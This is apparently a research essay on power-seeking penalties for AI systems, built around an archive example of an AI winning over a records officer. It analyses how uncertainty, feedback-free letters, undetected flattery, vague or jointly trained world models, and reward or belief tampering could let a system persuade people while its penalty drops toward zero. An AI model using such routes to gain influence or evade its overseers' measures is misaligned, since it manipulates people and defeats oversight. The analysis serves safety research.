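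The labels are also the model's own guesses about users, so they can't show whether those guesses are right. Someone may trust AI in general without being willing to do favors for a particular system. No published study appears to have looked for a representation of a user's loyalty to the system itself.

Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages in which users openly stated an attribute. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored at least 0.98 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on attributes that the model had inferred from natural conversation. A loyalty probe trained on users who openly state their loyalty might similarly miss those who never mention it.

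Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, came closer to detecting the moment when influence arises. They trained probes on the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to recognize whether someone in a conversation had been persuaded. They then applied them to conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The probes worked best around the middle of the conversation, where people usually decided.

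The probes worked less well on the final turns, even though the model had by then read the decision and everything after it. In one unsuccessful attempt at persuasion, the probe's estimate fell sharply when the person refused, but rose again when the conversation closed with "Have a nice day!" A variable representing the person's attitude would have to keep its value after the conversation moved on. The model was also reading other people's conversations, so the experiment doesn't show what a persuader represents about the person it is persuading.

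*TrustMI* (2026) reports that editing activations made six models rely more or less on user claims that the models couldn't check. This is evidence that a model can have an internal variable for trust that affects its behavior, but it concerns how far the assistant trusts the user, rather than how far the user trusts the assistant.

### Information that is readable but doesn't control the action

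A model may represent something accurately and still act as if it didn't. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on a task in which it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose to move that way.

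They measured the gap between belief and action by comparing the action the model took with the best action given what it seemed to believe:

R = max over a′ of E[V(a′)] − E[V(a)]

Here a is the action taken, V is the value of where an action leads, and E averages over the positions the model might think it is in. The researchers estimated the beliefs with probes and the values from the model's past choices. If the model always chose the best action according to its own beliefs and values, R would be zero. Across 3,194 decisions, R averaged 0.47 when the model had to act immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

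Reasoning made the actions fit the beliefs better, but the probes recovered the model's position less accurately afterwards. Okcu and colleagues could also predict how settled the model was on an action from one place in its activations. Pushing the activations there towards a particular action produced that action only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. When they instead added a sentence to the model's reasoning stating that its second choice was correct, the preferred action changed in most cases.

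They caution that the system may still have used the information, because they tried only certain edits in a simple setting with no people. But the results show why finding a loyalty signal with a probe would not prove that a system used it to choose its words. A system could also persuade people using information that no probe had found.

A signal that a probe can read could be useful for a power penalty even if the system itself didn't use it. The designer could feed the probe's output directly into the penalty calculation as the attitude variable that the world model lacks. The penalty would then depend on the probe's accuracy, even before the system had any incentive to change what the probe reads.

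Suppose a probe correctly classifies a records officer as loyal or neutral 80% of the time, and the calculation initially treats the two as equally likely. When the probe indicates loyalty, the predicted compliance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and otherwise it is 0.58. The prediction averages 0.63 for an officer who is actually neutral and 0.77 for a loyal one. Winning over the officer would appear to raise the attainable utility of each outcome by 0.14, when the true gain is 0.4. Even if the probe were right 95% of the time, the apparent gain would be only 0.32.

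## Not knowing whether persuasion took hold

The archive examples assumed that the system knows whether the records officer is loyal. In practice, a system that has tried to win someone over may not know whether it succeeded. The person may agree politely but stay neutral, or become loyal without showing it. This uncertainty can lower the penalty for persuasion, sometimes to zero.

### A second way to get the same outcome

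Suppose the conversation makes the officer loyal only 25% of the time. The system can instead apply to the archive's director, who takes over the decision from the officer and grants the request 60% of the time, whether it is for X or for Y. There is time to try only one of the two routes. To keep the figures simple, "X happens" is the only auxiliary goal, and the penalties are unscaled unless stated otherwise.

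Before the conversation, a request to the officer works half the time, so the director is the better choice and the attainable utility is 0.6. After the conversation, the officer complies with probability

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6

which is no better than the director. The attainable utility is still 0.6 and the penalty is zero, despite a one-in-four chance that the officer is now loyal.

If the system had a free and perfect test of loyalty, it could ask a loyal officer and otherwise apply to the director. Its attainable utility would be

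0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.675

for a penalty of 0.075. If the conversation were certain to work, the penalty would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

| Chance that the conversation works | Penalty with no test | Penalty with a free, perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.03 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the test, the penalty is the chance of success times 0.3. Without it, the penalty is zero until the chance of success passes 25%, because up to that point the system would do at least as well with the director.

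The zero is correct, because a system that can't tell a loyal officer from a neutral one gets X no more often after the conversation than before. But the officer may still be loyal, and the system may find that out later.

Uncertainty lowers the penalty here only because the answer would change what the system does. If there were no director, the system would ask the officer either way, and the conversation would raise the system's attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.6, with or without a test.

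### Tests the system could use

The system could test whether persuasion took hold by asking a direct question, or by asking for a small favor first. The designer doesn't have to add such tests to the penalty. Attainable utility assumes that the system pursues the goal as well as possible, and the best plan after the conversation is to run the test and then choose a route. The optimal value therefore already accounts for the test, even if the system never intends to run it. The penalty is lower only when no test is available, which gives the system a reason to stay uncertain.

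An imperfect test leads to a smaller penalty. A test that identifies loyal and neutral officers correctly 80% of the time indicates loyalty in 35% of cases, and in those cases the officer complies with probability 0.73. In the other 65%, the system applies to the director. The attainable utility is 0.645, so the penalty is 0.045, compared with 0.075 for a perfect test.

A small trial favor is a weaker test, since a neutral officer grants half of all requests. If the officer grants the favor, the chance that they are loyal rises from 25% to 37.5%, and the chance that they will comply with the real request rises to 65%. If they refuse, the system goes to the director. This brings the attainable utility to 0.63, for a penalty of 0.03.

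All of this depends on the model including the test. If the system could ask for a trial favor but its model left that option out, the calculated penalty would be zero.

### Why mixing channels loses capacity

The same uncertainty lowers empowerment even when the officer is the only route. Without the director, an officer who may or may not be loyal does as asked 60% of the time, so the system's empowerment is 1 − H(0.6) = 0.03 bits. If the system knows which kind of officer it has, its empowerment is 0.53 bits a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, an average of 0.13 bits. Not knowing therefore reduces its average empowerment by more than three-quarters.

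The loss occurs because a loyal officer's choice is good evidence of what the system asked for, while a neutral officer's choice is no evidence at all. An observer who doesn't know which officer made the choice has to treat it as weak evidence every time. In symbols, if M is the officer's loyalty and the system's request A has no effect on it, then

I(A; S′ | M) − I(A; S′) = I(A; M | S′)

The first term is the information that gets through when M is known, and the second is what gets through when it isn't. The right-hand side is what learning M would add for someone who has already seen the officer's choice. It can't be negative, so mixing two channels never gives more capacity than the average of their capacities. The loss can be total, as with the lamp whose wires someone had swapped on half the days.

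Empowerment is the same whether the system learns of the officer's loyalty before or after making its request, because an even mix of requests is best with either kind of officer and the system needs the knowledge only to interpret the result. Attainable utility is stricter, because knowing the officer's loyalty doesn't help a system that has already applied to the director.

### Loyalty discovered later

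Suppose the model contained no test, so the conversation received no penalty. A month later, before the decision, the officer writes to the system and offers to help with anything it needs. The system is now sure of the officer's loyalty, and its attainable utility has risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

Under the stepwise baseline, AUP never penalizes this increase. The officer is now loyal whether the system acts or does nothing, so the two branches don't differ. The increase came from an observation, and AUP penalizes only actions.

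If the model had instead predicted that a loyal officer might write, the conversation would have received a penalty of 0.075, just as with a free test, and the letter would have added nothing. This penalty is fair on average. If the system talked to 100 such officers, each with a separate decision to make, it could expect 25 of them to become loyal and its attainable utilities to rise by 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 in total, and the penalties would also add up to 7.5. If the model did not predict that officers might write, the system would gain just as much, but the penalties would add up to zero.

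The inaction baseline does catch the unexpected letter. In a world where the system never acted, the officer is still neutral and the attainable utility is 0.6. Once the system knows about the loyalty, it is penalized 0.3 at every step while the loyalty lasts, which adds up to 3 over ten steps. It receives no penalty if the officer turns out to be neutral.

The stepwise baseline of Turner and colleagues avoids this repetition by penalizing each change only when it happens, but with stored influence the system's model may not show the change at that moment. The inaction baseline also requires the model to represent what caused the loyalty. If the officer would have come to admire the system anyway, after hearing about it from colleagues, the officer may be loyal even in the world where the system does nothing.

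A designer might instead penalize any rise in attainable utility when the system discovers it. But this would also penalize the system for learning that the director is more generous than it thought, even though it did not cause that generosity.

### Average and worst-case penalties

The penalty was zero in the first example because the calculation averaged the loyal and neutral cases before comparing the result with doing nothing. A designer could instead compare each case with doing nothing and then average the gains. The gain is 0.3 if the officer is loyal and zero if the officer is neutral, which averages to 0.075. This is the same penalty as with a free, perfect test, but it no longer depends on what the system can find out. This method overstates the power of a system that will never learn whether it succeeded, but it also covers discoveries that the model leaves out, which seems a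 good tradeoff for a safety measure.

A more cautious designer could assume the worst case and apply a penalty of 0.3 to any conversation that might make the officer loyal, however unlikely that is. One advantage is that nobody has to estimate how likely a particular person is to be persuaded, which is difficult.

Assuming the worst case has the disadvantage of heavily penalizing ordinary work. Suppose that indexing the archive requires three routine conversations with the officer, each with a 1% chance of making them loyal. Averaging the gains gives a penalty of 0.003 per conversation. With the scale of 0.6 and Turner and colleagues' λ of 0.67, the three conversations together would reduce the system's reward by 0.01. In the worst case, each conversation wins the officer over, so the penalty is 0.3 every time and the total reduction is slightly more than 1, enough to cancel the entire reward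 for a task worth 1.

Turner and colleagues' results include a similar case of excessive caution. In their grids, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the system could no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore 1 and the total reward was 1 − λ, so the system never finished when λ was above 1.

One compromise is to take the worst case only over outcomes that are reasonably likely, for example by ignoring any chance below 5%. A system could then hold 20 conversations without penalty, each with a 4% chance of success, even though the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96²⁰ = 56%.

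Overman and Bayati avoid choosing a fixed level of caution. Too little allows unsafe actions and too much paralyzes the agent, so their method adjusts λ as the system works:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the loss observed at step t (in the simplest case, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise), α is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. They prove that the long-run rate of observed losses stays close to α. But a step with undetected persuasion counts as safe. With η at 0.1 and α at 5%, each safe step lowers λ by 0.005, so 100 steps of undetected persuasion would lower it by 0.5 when it should rise.

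### How long the effect of a conversation lasts

The 25% in the archive was arbitrary. Experiments on AI persuasion give some idea of the real uncertainty, though most concern political opinions, not loyalty to an AI system.

The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the humans included world-champion debaters and professional canvassers.

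The researchers contacted the participants in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 of them rated the policies again. The AI persuaders had originally shifted these participants' opinions by 12.9 points compared with the control group, and 1.9 points of that effect remained (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

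Earlier studies had shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also tested political opinions in the UK and followed up one group after a month. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI argued for one of the candidates in national elections. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), the AI shifted candidate preference by 2 to 3 points out of 100 in the US experiment, which had more than 2,300 participants.

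Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) also make durable change their central claim in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. GPT-4 Turbo gave people evidence against a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it fell by about 20%. Phelan reports in *Science*'s *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The researchers say their corrected analysis gives results of the same direction and similar size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

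Three other studies tested attitudes less tied to a particular policy or event. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats spent five minutes talking either to a bot that discussed how Republicans think or to a control bot that talked about cats and dogs. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) used an AI dialogue to make 400 people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could shift the moral judgments of about 50 people.

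| Study | Time until follow-up | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy views | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, policy views | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, candidate preference | 1 month | About a third |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | The reduction was still present |
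| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | A small part, about 0.15 standard deviations |
| *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, humility | 2 weeks | All of it |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, moral judgments | 2 weeks | All of it |

The last row is the weakest evidence. The gap between the moral chatbot and the control chatbot was slightly larger after two weeks (0.13 on the researchers' index) than immediately afterwards (0.11), but the sample was tiny and the later result was barely statistically significant.

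An estimate that assumes persuasion fades at a constant rate could be badly wrong about later months. In one experiment, about 40% of the effect on policy views remained after one month. At that rate, 0.01% would remain after ten months, but another experiment found that 14% did. The experiments used different AI models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the loss happens early and that a small remainder can last.

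Even an accurate average doesn't show how loyalty is distributed among officers, and the penalty can depend on that distribution. Suppose a conversation makes the officer loyal with certainty, and ten months later the average gain in compliance has fallen to 14% of the original 0.4, or 0.056. If every officer's loyalty has weakened equally, each complies 55.6% of the time, the director is still the better route, and the penalty for a decision ten months away is zero. If instead 14% of officers have stayed fully loyal and the rest have become neutral again, the system's attainable utility with a free, perfect test of loyalty is 0.14 × 0.9 + 0.86 × 0.6 = 0.642, for a penalty of 0.042.

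Either case would be hard for the system itself to detect. Researchers can measure a shift of a few points because they compare thousands of people with a control group. A system talking to one officer can't observe what that officer would have believed without the conversation.

Published figures for persistence also measure different things. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) measured people's beliefs again about a month after they discussed the assassination of Charlie Kirk with an AI. It reports a coefficient for how much of people's immediate change in belief persisted, whatever had caused that change. The paper notes that this is not a causal effect. Something that influenced people's answers both just after the conversation and a month later, but not just before it, could distort the coefficient, though the paper describes this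 as unlikely because the first two measurements were only minutes apart. A comparison with a control group at follow-up is a safer basis for a world model.

Nearly all these results come from single conversations, whereas an officer who works with a system may talk to it every day. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was at first better than a textbook at correcting false beliefs, but it had lost much of this advantage after two months. The paper suggests that keeping the advantage might require follow-up support, which a system could provide if it could talk to the officer again. *Talk2AI* (2026) attempts to address the lack of data on repeated conversations with a dataset of people discussing one topic with the same AI model over four weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the real-world consequences to depend on how often people talk to AI.

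### The gap between what people say and what they do

Most persuasion studies measure opinions rather than actions, such as doing a favor. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cautions that effects on beliefs, intentions and behavior are not interchangeable.

The best evidence on this comes from two separate experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 participants in total. An AI talked to UK adults for about seven minutes, trying to get them to sign one of eight real petitions. Those who agreed had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

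The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was one of the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight strategies at getting signatures. It increased signatures by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

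These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individuals, so they don't show that a person's opinion has no bearing on what that person does. They are also imprecise, since with 15 points the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.05 runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. A more informative result is that opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

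Lin and colleagues found a similar split in the US election. The AI shifted candidate preferences mostly among its candidate's opponents, but made its candidate's existing supporters more likely to say they would vote. The study measured voting intentions rather than recorded votes. After a conversation with the pro-Trump AI, Trump supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.6 points higher on average, while Harris supporters showed no significant change.

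A power penalty based on stated attitudes would therefore miss much of an AI's influence over people who are already sympathetic. For example, if the auxiliary goal is to get one participant's signature, and that participant supported the petition from the start, a model that predicts signing only from stated support would estimate almost no gain from the conversation, even though supporters accounted for most of the extra signatures. Asking the records officer how they feel about the system is likewise a poor test of loyalty, whereas a trial favor at least measures behavior.

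Effects on behavior can fade as well. In another of their experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants £1 to keep or donate to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect. This is close to a direct test of stored influence, because it measures what people do later. But an AI trying to use its influence would probably ask again, and a new request might get a better response from someone it had persuaded before.

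What people say and what they do can even move in opposite directions over time. In a talk titled *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) of the UK's AI Security Institute described a month-long trial with 3,500 people, in which the AI systems varied in how strongly they encouraged users to treat them as companions. Participants sought more AI companionship over the month while enjoying it less. A model that measured attachment by how much people said they liked the conversations would estimate that the system's influence was fading.

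### People who hide their views

An officer may have reasons to hide their loyalty, for example if the archive forbids staff from doing favors for the system. Neutral officers may pretend to be loyal, out of politeness or to see what the system will ask for.

Both kinds of concealment weaken a test that relies on asking officers whether they are loyal. With the same 25% chance of success, if a loyal officer admits to being loyal only half the time and a neutral one never claims to be, the system asks the officer for X in 12.5% of cases and applies to the director in the rest. Its attainable utility is then 0.6375, and the penalty is 0.0375, half of what it would be if every officer were honest. If instead all the loyal officers admit it but a third of the neutral ones also claim to be loyal, the penalty is 0.05, although 25% of officers are loyal in both cases.

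Experimenters face a version of this problem because participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain this way. That is a good reason to think some of the original change was real, but it doesn't show how much. The 11 points that disappeared could have been partly politeness and partly real change that faded.

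Some evidence suggests that AI systems are good at getting people to reveal what they would rather keep private. In a talk, Gausen described games in which 16,000 people talked to a partner who might be an AI. The players had an incentive not to share information if it was, but the AI systems were still better than humans at extracting secrets from them. The talk gave no figures for how often the systems succeeded, and drawing out information in a game is easier than establishing whether someone would break a rule for the system. But a system with this skill would have something close to the free test in the archive example, and a model that underestimated the skill would set the penalty too low.

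## When a vague model of people lowers the penalty

A system whose world model can't tell loyal people from neutral ones receives little or no penalty for winning them over. A planner may therefore favor ways of influencing people that give it no feedback. Training may also make the model vaguer, if the penalized reward adjusts the model as well as the system's behavior. Developers may leave people out of the model because that saves money and improves the system's scores.

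### Influence without feedback

A planner with a fixed model cannot choose to know less about people in general, but it can choose actions from which it will learn less. In the earlier example, persuasion makes the records officer loyal 25% of the time and the director is the alternative. Suppose the system can persuade the officer either in a live conversation or through a letter that the officer won't answer. The replies in the conversation test the officer's loyalty without a separate step, so the penalty is 0.075. The letter reveals nothing, so its penalty is zero. With the scale of 0.6 and a λ of 0.67, choosing the letter makes the reward 0.08 higher.

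The planner has a reason to send the letter only if a loyal officer would help with the task unprompted, for example by delivering boxes for indexing sooner. If the system could benefit from the loyalty only by knowing about it, avoiding the replies would lose that benefit. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls an observation *material* if making it unobservable would reduce the expected utility an agent could attain. In these terms, the planner gains by avoiding observations that are material to an auxiliary goal but not to its task.

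AUP limits this incentive because it penalizes losses. Switching off a camera that the system already uses would lower its attainable utilities, so the planner can't reduce its penalty that way. A penalty on the level of empowerment leaves the incentive in place, because a system that senses less has less empowerment. Averaging the gains case by case would remove the letter's advantage by giving it the same penalty as the conversation.

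Fixed models also contain errors, and Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that arguments win officers over but fails to predict that flattery does too. A system that learns by trial and error will then come to favour flattery, because it works and brings no penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real events from the model's predictions, and lower the reward where the predictions look unrealistic. That would help with flattery only if the data included what flattered officers did later.

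### Training the model on the penalized reward

Most systems that learn a world model train the model and the policy, which chooses the actions, on separate objectives. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the model learns to fit recorded experience and the policy learns from events that the model generates. The model is therefore not rewarded for predicting a low penalty.

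Some methods mix the two objectives on purpose. To encourage exploration, Mete and colleagues push the model's forecasts towards outcomes with high reward. In simplified form, the model maximizes

α × (expected reward) + (average log-probability of the recorded data)

where α sets how much the reward counts. On a benchmark of Atari games, this raised the average score from 97% of human performance to 153%, so developers have a practical reason to train models this way.

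Eysenbach and colleagues go further and train the model and the policy on a single shared objective. In an environment with some randomness, the model that scores best on the simpler version of this objective gives each course of events a probability proportional to its true probability times its total reward, so it differs from the true model. For example, suppose a neutral officer complies half the time, and the total reward is 2 if the officer complies and 1 otherwise. The best-scoring model then gives compliance a probability of two-thirds.

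Neither paper uses a power penalty, but the archive example shows what could happen if a designer subtracted one from the reward. Suppose a loyal officer adds 0.4 to the expected reward for the system's task. With an accurate model, the penalty of 0.54 exceeds this gain, so the system leaves the officer alone. If the model instead merges loyal and neutral officers, the penalty is zero and the system gains 0.4.

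The merger makes the model's predictions worse, but not by much. The usual measure of prediction loss is how many bits of surprise the model has left, on average, when it sees what happens. If loyal and neutral officers are equally common, a model that separates them has an average loss of

½ H(0.9) + ½ H(0.5) = 0.73 bits

each time it predicts whether an officer will comply. The merged model predicts 70% compliance for everyone and has a loss of H(0.7) = 0.88 bits. Merging therefore costs 0.15 bits per encounter.

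If one in every 1,000 of the model's predictions is about an officer's compliance, merging raises its average loss by 0.00015 bits. The 0.4 gain in reward outweighs this for any α above about 0.0004. When loyal officers are rarer, merging adds less loss per encounter, 0.05 bits if one officer in ten is loyal and 0.005 bits if one in a hundred is. Joint training would therefore put the least pressure on the model to preserve the distinction when the system has few followers, which is when a penalty could do most to prevent it from gaining more.

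The merger benefits the system only if it still gets the officer's help. If the system uses the merged model to choose its actions as well as to calculate the penalty, the conversation looks useless as well as harmless, so the system has no reason to hold it. The standard method protects against this problem because its policy learns only from events the model simulates. The risk arises when the policy learns from real rewards, and so discovers that the conversation works, while the penalty comes from a model that the same rewards can make vague.

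Reducing α over time can also help. Mete and colleagues cite a 1982 proof that the model still converges to the truth if α shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of observations. That proof covers ordinary rewards in environments where the agent sees the full state. An officer's loyalty is hidden, and a power penalty depends on the model itself, so the proof doesn't directly apply here.

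### What pushes the detail back in

A designer can score predictions about people separately instead of averaging them with all the others. The full 0.15 bits then count against the merger, so α would have to exceed 0.37 for merging to be worthwhile, roughly a thousand times the earlier threshold.

Some tasks also require telling loyal officers from the others. Suppose the system often has to choose between asking an officer and applying to the director, who grants 60% of requests. If half the officers are loyal and the system knows which, it can ask the loyal ones and otherwise apply to the director, for a success rate of 75%. With the merged model, it always asks the officer and succeeds 70% of the time. It therefore loses 0.05 per choice on average, so eight choices cancel the 0.4 gained by merging.

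The theorem in *General agents contain world models* supports the same conclusion, but it shows only that a capable agent's policy encodes an accurate model. It doesn't guarantee that the part of the system that calculates the penalty also has that information.

Even a model with no incentive to be vague can fail to learn something that barely improves its predictions. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, trained models to predict the next observation in an artificial environment. Each run had a hidden parameter that no single observation revealed, but that could be estimated from how successive observations were related. A simple calculation on the input recovered the parameter with an R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, but Vakalis could not recover it from the internal state of any of the five models tested. Learning it would have reduced their prediction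 loss by only 0.32% to 0.35%.

Vakalis then trained the same kind of model to predict the parameter as well. In one run, the parameter could be recovered from the model's state with an R² of 0.78. In another, the model memorized its training examples instead, until Vakalis gave the extra task ten times as much weight. The experiment was exploratory, used one environment and involved no people. A model could overlook loyalty even more easily in the archive example, because learning to tell the two kinds of officer apart would reduce its average loss by only about 0.015%, if that loss is 1 bit per prediction.

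A separate prediction objective also can't supply missing data. Mete and colleagues describe the classic control theory result that a learning system may settle on a model that is correct only for the actions it takes. A system that talks to officers in training but never asks them for anything could predict all its experience perfectly and still be unable to predict what a loyal officer would do for it.

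### Models that keep only what matters for reward

Developers have good reasons to leave things out of a world model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model's limited capacity should be used for what planning requires, which saves memory and computation. They see this principle behind several successful systems, including the game-playing program MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) builds on the idea and notes that such models can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task. *TaskSense* (2026) filters out irrelevant visual information before it reaches the model.

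Grimm and colleagues define the principle in terms of value functions, which give the total future reward expected from each state. Planners calculate these values step by step, revising each state's value according to where the next action might lead. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions if they produce the same revisions for every pairing of a policy with a value function from those sets.

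If the archive system's designer chooses only value functions for indexing, a model that merges the two kinds of officer can qualify. Adding a value function for "X happens" rules out the merged model if one of the chosen policies asks for X, because a loyal officer then picks X with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.5. If none of the policies makes a request, both officers pick X half the time and the merged model still qualifies. The designer therefore has to include policies that make requests as well as the auxiliary goals.

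As the designer adds policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains. Grimm and colleagues prove that the space of qualifying models has at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, m the number of independent policies and k the number of independent value functions. With 10 states, 2 actions, 2 policies and 5 value functions, the limit is 100 dimensions, so the model could still be wrong in many ways. With 10 value functions, the limit is zero. Training a model to get right the five random auxiliary goals that sufficed for AUP in small grid worlds would therefore not guarantee an accurate model.

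In another of Vakalis's experiments, how much a model learned depended on how many separate things it had to predict. The environment had four hidden quantities. A model that learned from a single reward based on all four captured them with an R² of only 0.10, while a model that had to predict each one reached 0.77. Giving a single target more weight did not make up for the missing ones. In the archive, a reward for officers' overall helpfulness might teach a model how helpful they are on average, but not which officer would release a file and which would admit a visitor. Vakalis also found that models learned the relevant quantities without help from the reward when each observation showed all of them directly, but loyalty is rarely that visible.

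Developers could also favor a vague model without meaning to. They might compare two versions of the archive system. One represents loyalty, avoids the conversation and completes its task 50% of the time. The other merges the officers, holds the conversation, completes the task 90% of the time and has a calculated penalty of zero. The second version looks more capable and safer, so choosing by score would favor the vague model, as joint training would.

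### Tampering with rewards and beliefs

An agent might also change its own model through its actions, for example by deleting the records it learns from. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied a related problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. They used causal influence diagrams, where arrows run from an agent's decisions, through whatever they affect, to its reward. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to the reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

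In one example, an agent gets reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes instead of what it sees, because an agent that has added the fakes can work out that the diamonds aren't there. A power penalty based on the agent's own world model similarly relies on its beliefs. But the reward then depends on the model, so the agent might gain by changing the model.

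Whether an agent has an incentive to make its model vaguer depends on how it plans. If it evaluates all future outcomes with the model it has today, deleting the loyalty variable tomorrow won't lower the penalty, because today's model still includes loyalty. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence its model if it also plans as though it will keep using today's model to choose its actions. If it instead takes into account that a different model would change its later actions, it may have an incentive to preserve the current one. That would discourage it from making an accurate model vague, but it could also lead it to resist corrections to a model that already merges the officers.

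These results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail if, say, operators inspected the model to decide whether to shut the system down. The results also concern what an agent has reason to do and don't apply to a training algorithm that adjusts the model directly, so the incentive created by joint training remains.

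The beliefs also have to include the relevant facts. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict observations needs to represent something only if some possible future observation would reveal it. If the system never observes whether officers grant its requests, it may not represent their loyalty, even if it perfectly remembers everything it has seen.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that what the user wants is fixed. If an agent can change what people believe or want, it may have an incentive for *belief tampering*, changing the beliefs of the people who help train it in ways the designer did not intend. An agent that tries to learn what its user wants and then provide it has no reason to tamper if the user's preferences are fixed. But if its actions can change those preferences, and so affect its reward, the agent could gain by making the user easier to please.

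Some designs remove this path. An agent that plans as though its current reward function will never change gains nothing by changing the user's mind. Developers could also use a person's feedback only to train a new agent, so that the agent that influenced the person doesn't benefit. A third option is to reward the agent as the user would have if the agent had followed a safe policy. Everitt and colleagues analyze this option for fixed preferences. When preferences can change, it requires a model of how the agent's actions change people. A model without attitude variables would make the same predictions about the user whether or not the agent had talked to them, so it couldn't remove the effect of the conversation.

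### People who prefer not to know

People also avoid information that could make a profitable choice harder to justify. In a classic experiment described by Big Think, one participant chooses between receiving $5 and $6, and can decide whether to find out how the choice affects someone else's payment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. According to Neuroscience News, 40% of people given the option chose not to learn the consequences of their actions. People were 15.6 percentage points more likely to be generous when the experimenters told them the consequences than when they could remain ignorant.

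Wanting an excuse is only part of why people avoid learning the consequences of their choices. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that people who chose to learn them were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who were told automatically. This suggests that more generous people are more willing to look. Some of those who don't look may just not care about the other person's payment.

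The best comparison is with developers, who might have to restrict a profitable system if they studied its influence over people. But the experiments involved small, one-off choices by individuals, so the 40% figure is weak evidence of how often a company would avoid such a study.

The comparison is weaker for AI systems. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked four language models whether to launch a product, such as a healthcare system, and let them inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%.

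Tafveez then used 50 selected scenarios to test why models skip the evidence. The table shows how often they inspected it under four sets of conditions.

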